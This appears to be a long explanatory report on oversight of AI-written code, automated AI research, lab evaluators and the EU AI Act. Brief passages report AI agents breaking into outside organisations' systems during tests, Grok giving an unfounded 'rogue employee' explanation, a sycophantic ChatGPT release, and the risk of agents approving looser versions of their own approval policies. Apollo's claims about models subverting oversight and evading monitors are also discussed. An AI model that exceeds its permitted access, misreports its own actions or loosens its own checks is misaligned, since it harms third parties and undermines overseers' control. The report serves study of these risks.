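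Before xAI published Grok's prompts, users could see its odd replies but not the instructions behind them. Afterwards, they could read that xAI had told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as Newsday reported. But a published prompt doesn't show instructions that other software adds, as it did in July. Users also couldn't rely on Grok to explain the changes. It produced a reply blaming a "rogue employee" for the May incident, but there is no sign that it had access to xAI's records of who made the change.

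## AI-written code: what happens to human review when output doubles

xAI required someone to review a change to Grok's prompt before it took effect. Software teams have long had a similar rule for ordinary code. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, which shows the proposed lines and explains them. A colleague reads it, comments, and approves or rejects it. If the colleague approves, the programmer merges the change into the shared code. Coding agents can now write a pull request in minutes, but they haven't made people read any faster.

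### Why pipeline code passes through review

Automated tests usually run on a pull request before a person reads it. The reviewer looks for what the tests can't detect, such as a change that works but solves the wrong problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists other purposes of review: spreading knowledge through a team, keeping people aware of what is changing, and giving them shared ownership of the code. On GitHub, a team can require a set number of approvals before a change can be merged.

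A careless code review can disable a machine learning pipeline's other checks, because many of the human decisions in the pipeline end up as code. At the payments company, the definition of fraud, the list of groups to compare and the half-point limit on wrongful flags are all set in code files. An engineer could raise that limit to five points by editing one line. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, the gate would still run every night, but it would pass the candidate that doubled wrongful flags among people who send money abroad.

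### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence on how AI affects code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one unnamed, mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

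The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 28 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly six pull requests a month. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

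The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Little of the increase came with the announcement. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 50 per cent. Their other methods gave different estimates, one statistically insignificant, so they are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase.

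The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study didn't measure the value of the added code, which may be wordier or less useful than what people wrote before.

### Where the extra reviewing went

Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. On average, each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests as before.

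| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comments | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests also grew, the number without human review rose faster than the percentage without it. At first, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If those 100 became 310, and 32 per cent had no human review, about 99 would go through without one, roughly nine times as many.

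Nearly all the decline was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, and AI reviewers may have already dealt with the minor points. Still, the figures are what one would expect if reviewers had no more attention to give.

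Delays support that explanation. In 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged changes. This figure fell in 2026, but mainly because more changes skipped thorough review. Careful reviewers had not become faster. Among changes that people commented on, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with 63 before the surge.

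The company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written by the end of the period. Pull requests with this label were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to finish once a person had begun reviewing.

Open-source projects may be moving in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged pull requests from agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for code written by people, which stayed at about 14 per cent. But for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends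 on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Under the independence standard that bank regulators set in 2011, the developer would count as the author.

### What flat revert rates leave out

A revert undoes a merged change. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and individual developers' revert rates did not rise after they adopted AI. If weaker review had let through a lot more obviously broken code, reverts would probably have risen.

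The researchers also checked how often a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same place within a week. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. But they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were doing more work overall rather than repairing AI's mistakes.

Both measures are weak at detecting less obvious faults. Before a team reverts a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than repair it. A change that made the payments company's model flag honest customers more often would produce no error message, so it might stay in place for months. Duplicated code and confusing designs can take even longer to cause trouble. A team is less likely to notice these problems when fewer people read the code.

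Teams also repair many faults without reverting anything. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers had no record of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

At a constant fault rate, more changes cause more harm. If 2 per cent of changes harm customers, 100 changes include two harmful ones and 310 include about six. A steady revert rate also doesn't prove that the lost human reviews were unnecessary, because better models or the new AI reviewers may have made up for them. The figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely at a company with generous budgets and much recent code, but they don't show whether slower damage is building up.

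### Thirty hours of reviewing

A team that has 30 hours a week for review and spends 30 minutes on each change can review 60 changes a week. If AI doubles the number of changes to 120, the team can leave half of them unread or spend 15 minutes on each. The changes may also be longer. If they grew from 35 lines to 61, as the median did in the study, 15 minutes would give reviewers about 15 seconds a line, down from about 51.

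The team could instead sort changes by risk. If 24 of the 120 are high-risk, reviewing each for 45 minutes takes 18 hours. The remaining 12 hours are enough to review a quarter of the other 96 for 30 minutes each.

| Method | Changes reviewed | Time for each | Changes unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old pace | 60 | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Review everything | 120 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| Sort by risk | 24 high-risk and 24 others | 45 minutes for high-risk, 30 for others | 72 |

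Sorting leaves more changes unread than keeping the old pace does, but it gives reviewers more time for the dangerous ones than they had before AI arrived. The team should choose the other 24 at random. Otherwise reviewers may pick short or familiar changes, and nobody will learn what the rest are like.

A random sample is more likely to include a repeated mistake than an isolated one. If one of the 96 lower-risk changes contains a fault, a reviewer has a one in four chance of reading it. If an agent has made the same mistake in eight of them, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about 91 per cent. A reviewer who spots the mistake can search for the other instances and correct the agent's instructions.

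The method depends on sorting the changes correctly. The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since raising the limit on wrongful flags takes one line. The payments company might class a change as high-risk if it affects training labels, release gates, access rights or customers' money. Reviewers also used to rely partly on the author's reputation, but that has become less useful. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's work, because he can't tell how much attention the author gave it.

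Sorting also helps only temporarily. If output doubles again and the proportions stay the same, the 48 high-risk changes alone will take 36 hours to review. The team will then have to find more reviewers, accept shallower reviews of high-risk changes, or merge less. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer.

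### What reviewers say about the work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 per cent said easier. More than half felt more drained by reviewing than before. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47 per cent said more often than before and 19 per cent said less often.

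Some of the extra work comes from authors who don't understand their own changes. Forty-nine per cent of respondents said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, while 26 per cent said it had become less common. One interviewee described coaching an agent through the change's human author, who passed the review comments to it and took no responsibility for the result.

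Of those surveyed, 82 per cent had used AI for reviewing, and most respondents to a question about its effects thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because heavy workloads had led them to adopt the tools. Over half of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

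Respondents most often favoured having authors check their own work before asking a colleague to read it. They also wanted authors to explain what a change was for. Both steps move work back to the person who asked for the code, which leaves more of the 30 hours for judgement. These are the opinions of the 9 per cent of people who responded, and the study didn't test whether the steps reduce faults.

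*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, had similar results. Reviewers didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work them out, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

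### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A company could respond by requiring its senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cited Financial Times reporting on such a rule at Amazon. After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers reportedly needed a senior engineer's approval for any change they had made with AI's help. The newspaper had seen an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to such changes.

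Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who used AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that less senior engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune later cited a Financial Times report that an early version of the briefing had mentioned AI-assisted changes, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

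Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these accounts, but the accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes extra approvals and documentation for critical systems, and Amazon could have tightened those checks for all engineers without creating a special rule for AI.

A rule based on a system's importance would also be easier to sustain than one for all AI-written code. At the company that doubled its output, a rule for AI-written code would have covered about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026. If senior engineers supplied ten of the example team's 30 hours, and junior colleagues submitted 100 AI-assisted changes a week, each change would get six minutes. Senior engineers would have to sign off on every change without enough time to understand it.

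Reviewing AI-written code would not necessarily have prevented the incident that Amazon acknowledged either, because the AI's role there was to supply advice. Amazon said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limits on what a single action can affect would help whether the bad idea came from a wiki, a colleague or an AI tool. GeekWire reports that Amazon also attributed an earlier cloud service disruption to a user who set access rights incorrectly. That may be accurate, but it is an incomplete explanation because the company decides how much damage a user's error can do.

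### From AI comments to AI approval

The companies that sell coding agents have responded to the shortage of reviewers by automating more of the review. When GitHub's Copilot agent submits code, GitHub normally waits for a person to click a button before running the project's automated workflows, because these may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could remove this step. It acknowledged the risk but said that the wait slowed work down.

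In August, GitHub (2026) let Copilot automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count towards the number of approvals a project requires. This feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval lapses if anyone adds new code. Together, these features appear to let Copilot write a change and supply a required approval for it.

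In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that each of the company's engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and that people were skimming many pull requests. The company released an AI reviewer that commented on code but did not approve it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic said that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the tool's findings as wrong. The second figure suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed.

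On 23 November, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Ship, which can also approve changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts. One agent reviews a pull request. Another fixes problems and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge anything. The third applies a policy file the team has written, approving routine changes and sending others to a person. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can go from pull request to shared code without human involvement if GitHub's automatic merging is switched on.

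Anthropic says its Claude Code team, where Claude writes most of the code, more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures and, as in the earlier study, counting reverts misses faults that go unnoticed. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team would still have reverted 20 per cent more changes than before. The company describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, so the results don't show how well AI approval works by itself.

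Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security faults, and advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode. In this mode the software gives a verdict but doesn't control the merge, so a team can compare its decisions with those of human reviewers. If the software would have approved 300 changes and people rejected six of them, the team could use those six to see where its policy was too loose. But the comparison depends on the quality of the human reviews, so close agreement would mean very little if people approved most of the 300 without reading them.

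An AI reviewer may also overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. If each of two reviewers misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in a hundred will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Using the same underlying model to write and review code makes shared mistakes more likely, just as training two bank models on the same flawed records does.

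Some companies want people out of code review altogether. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. Removing people makes more sense when they approve changes without reading them, since such approvals add delay but little protection. However, reading code teaches people how a system works. One engineer in the study was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended because reviewing was the main way he kept up with the product. Like the industrial operators Bainbridge described, people who stop reading code may be unable to take over when the software fails.

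### Who answers when software approves software

Suppose an engineer at the payments company asks an agent to tidy the code that prepares data on foreign transfers. The agent's version treats transfers with no country listed as domestic. The tests pass, a second agent finds no problem, and a third approves the change because the team's policy classes data preparation as routine. The next model wrongly suspends hundreds of customers. The record shows that people made the request and set the policy, but no person reviewed the change.

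The software can't be accountable in Bovens's sense, because it can't face consequences. The engineer asked for the change and should be able to explain why it was needed and how they checked the result. But if the company told engineers they didn't have to read routine changes, others bear most of the responsibility. Whoever wrote the policy should answer for classing data preparation as routine, since errors in data can affect every later model. Managers should answer for the number of changes they demanded and the hours they allowed for reviewing them. The vendor should answer for whether its product followed the policy and whether its claims were accurate. The vendor's warning that the tool can miss bugs gives the customer a reason to keep other checks, but it doesn't excuse the vendor if the tool approves changes the policy reserved for people.

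An approval policy resembles the FDA's change control plans, in that people approve a rule once and software then applies it many times. But a device manufacturer needs the regulator's agreement to loosen its plan, while a software team can quickly loosen its own policy without outside approval. Because the policy is a file in the shared code, an agent could propose a looser version and another agent could approve it. A company can prevent this by requiring a named person, outside the team if possible, to approve every change to the policy. It should also record which version of the policy allowed each merge, so that anyone investigating the suspended accounts can find who approved the rule that let the code merge without human review.

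## Automated AI research: people supervising work they may not read

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to build their next models, so an error that reviewers miss can affect later models too. Suppose an agent writes a faulty safety test, nobody reads the test closely, and a flawed model passes it. Researchers may then use that model to write and review code for its successor. People still approve each step, but they may not have designed the experiments or read the code.

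### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that OpenAI and Google also say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

These shares are a poor guide to research output, since coding is only part of the job and AI may use more lines than a person would. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated from this that, if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa adds that some colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked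 the mathematics but no second person did.

Anthropic also reported that, for August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, measured on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, that person doesn't have to understand the work. Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude classifies its own contribution.

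On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for software that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based its claim on its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) notes. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. For now, according to OpenAI, people still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

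By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Even if those people spent all their time checking on agents, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Agents still needed help with longer tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months. More than half had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention, but not how closely they checked the work. They may have read the code and found a flaw, or only seen an error message and told the agent to try again. A lower rate next year could mean that agents had improved or that people had stopped looking.

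More recent figures come from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and seldom let it work alone.

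The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that they were about twelve times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

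### Review in open-source AI projects

No leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce, so Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They identified AI-written pull requests by the traces that some tools leave, such as a tool's name in the record of a change. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 per cent of pull requests had such traces. The true share is higher, because many tools leave none.

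The researchers counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The table shows the results for June 2026.

| Type of pull request | Number merged | Reviewed, counting each pull request equally | Reviewed, weighting projects by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Detected AI | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% |
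| From very high-volume accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% |

When each pull request counts equally, AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, with a typical gap of about eight percentage points over the whole period. The gap disappears when projects with more core contributors are given more weight. In a hypothetical example, one project has five core contributors and reviews 60 per cent of its 900 AI-written pull requests, while another has 45 core contributors and reviews 90 per cent of its 100. The combined review rate is 63 per cent if every pull request counts equally, but 87 per cent if each project is weighted by its number of core contributors.

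The low rate for AI-written code therefore seems to come mainly from projects where relatively few people merge a lot of it. In other projects, reviewers treated it much like other code. The equal count is still the better measure of how much unreviewed code gets merged.

The high-volume accounts are harder to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues describe these "fleet operators" as accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. But they identified the 42 accounts by volume alone, counting any that had merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, and did not check whether AI had written the code. Even in early 2024, people reviewed only about half of these accounts' changes. By June 2026 the accounts produced 15 per cent of merged pull requests and almost two-fifths of those that nobody had reviewed. Among projects active throughout the study, their review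 rate fell less, to a median of about 40 per cent.

Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on every type of pull request. In early 2024, they left about four per thousand lines on changes from ordinary accounts. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without detected AI and 1.4 on AI-written ones. Reviewers may have spread the same attention over more code. AI may also produce longer code that doesn't need more comments, and some of the code without detected AI was probably AI-written too. At the company that doubled its output, by contrast, the share of changes with any human review also fell.

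### An oral examination for research teams

A reviewer can approve a change without being able to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly in a "comprehension audit". It resembles a thesis defence, and work can be stopped if the team fails.

The auditors would work inside a laboratory for months, following its code, experiments and planned releases. They would then select contributions to audit, some for their importance, some because human review seemed to be declining, and some at random. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions, and it could involve hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results would be accountable for the whole contribution, however much of it AI had done.

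The auditors would prepare without telling the team, then call its members at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. The team wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because researchers generally can't.

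Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the software ignores runs that stop early. It fills in their missing scores with the median from completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request and the automated tests had passed.

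A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills specific gaps, or fail. A team that failed would have to pause development of the affected work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until it showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. A team could appeal to a review board, which would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team couldn't use the extra time to study. The pause would normally stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline or worse performance reviews, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

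The proposal resembles the effective challenge that bank regulators expect, but extends it to generative AI, which their 2026 guidance excludes.

### Cost, cramming and the lack of a trial

Auditing a random sample takes less work than auditing every contribution. If teams would fail an audit on one contribution in ten, 22 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on one in twenty, the same chance requires 45 audits. Finding a failure gives auditors a reason to investigate further, but doesn't identify the other contributions that nobody understands.

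Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from laboratory staff. This excludes the time to train the auditors and give them access. A binding system would take more time, because researchers would have to understand their agents' work before approving it. They could then supervise fewer agents, so the laboratory would lose some of the speed it gained from automation.

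Teams might cram before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors would ask follow-up questions and check the records for signs that somebody understood the work when they approved it. A researcher who had studied an AI-written explanation in advance would be harder to deal with. The researcher would learn something useful if the explanation was correct, but auditors might not notice if it was wrong, because they may use AI to prepare too.

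Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Their proposed pilot would test practical matters, such as whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 per cent of the time, and wouldn't stop any work. The researchers acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether staff understood their work or the audit had missed gaps.

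An audit of understanding also doesn't establish that a result is correct. In a second fictional example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports only the second run, and can't justify leaving out the first. The engineer still passes the audit because the team understands what it did and why its reasoning was flawed. The auditors recommend more rigorous analysis.

### Evidence before training continues

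A laboratory needs more than checks on individual pieces of research to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training. It can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. It can also let outside evaluators examine its work from inside the laboratory.

| | Comprehension audit | Safety case for training | Embedded evaluators |
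|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether people understand a piece of research | Whether it is safe to continue training a model | The laboratory's risks, incidents and practices |
| Who judges | Independent auditors | The laboratory, perhaps with outside advice | An outside organisation |
| After a bad result | The affected work stops | Training stops, if the laboratory follows its own rule | Evaluators can publish their findings |

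OpenAI tightened its rules on training after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In September it reported that it now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Checks made only at release would have come too late, because the models in the July incident were running inside the company.

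Apollo Research, an outside research group, is assessing four claims at OpenAI that show what such an argument might contain. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists them as follows: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims partly back each other up, since monitoring, for example, might still find a problem that the tests miss. But if nobody understands the software that runs the tests and the monitors, a single fault could weaken several claims at once.

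The laboratory also decides whether its own argument is good enough, while competing with other companies to finish training. In terms of the 2011 bank guidance, this would be like letting developers approve their own model.

Restricting work on one model may not slow research much. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. The restriction may have reduced the risk from Astra, but researchers largely moved on to other experiments, which also needed supervision.

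### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the researchers can't see customer data or privileged legal communications, and generally can't see the design of Anthropic's models.

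Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

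Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get teams of rotating examiners, while six people at a laboratory would spend most of their time just keeping up. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR depends mainly on publicity.

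METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research predates Amodei's proposal and was separate from it, but it shows what outsiders can achieve with good access. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold.

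METR published that review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. It had just said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind, since an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company might soon reach this point.

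Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

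OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors get only the resources each assessment needs, not the general access an employee has.

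These evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is correct, other employees may now be more cautious about raising concerns with outsiders. An agreement that specified what staff may disclose, and protected them for disclosing it, would reduce that problem.

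Money can also weaken evaluators' independence, because an evaluator with other business to lose has a reason to soften its findings. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it computing credits and access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic has also appointed the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

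### Agents that reached outside systems

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got into the real systems of outside organisations. In each case the laboratory was both developer and deployer, running its own model for its own purposes, so it couldn't pass the blame to an end-user.

Both companies disclosed what had happened. In its September account, OpenAI took responsibility as an organisation for fixing the failure and described the shutdown, the pause in training and the stricter controls that followed. It did not identify who had decided that the earlier safeguards were sufficient. The public had learned similarly little about individual decisions when the company took responsibility for the sycophantic version of ChatGPT.

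Blame is harder to divide when a laboratory hires a contractor to build or run a test. Each may have expected the other to check that the agents couldn't get out of the test environment. The contractor should answer for any difference between the environment it promised and the one it supplied. The laboratory knows more about what its model can do and decides to run it, so it should answer for failing to verify the contractor's work. A bank has a similar duty to validate a model it buys from a vendor. Neither the laboratory nor the contractor can fairly blame the organisation whose systems the agents entered, because that organisation had not agreed to take part.

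METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident, and METR later investigated Anthropic's. Both groups could question the companies' accounts and publish their conclusions, but could not impose penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation into the AI industry as a whole, has legal powers that the two groups lack.

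## The EU AI Act: duties split between provider and deployer

After the laboratories' security incidents in 2026, outsiders had to work out who should be held responsible for what. The EU AI Act tries to settle much of that in advance. It gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer has fewer duties. This division works well when one company sells a finished product to another, but less well when the buyer retrains it.

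### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices.

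A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The provider must document its reasons for claiming this exemption, and can't claim it for a system that profiles people. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore almost always high-risk. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions usually isn't, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "it is just a chatbot" isn't a legal analysis, because classification depends on what the system is for and how a company actually uses it. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

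### What the provider has to build

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the main articles on these duties as they stood in July 2026. Under Article 16, a provider must ensure that its system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must also run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, register the system and correct faults.

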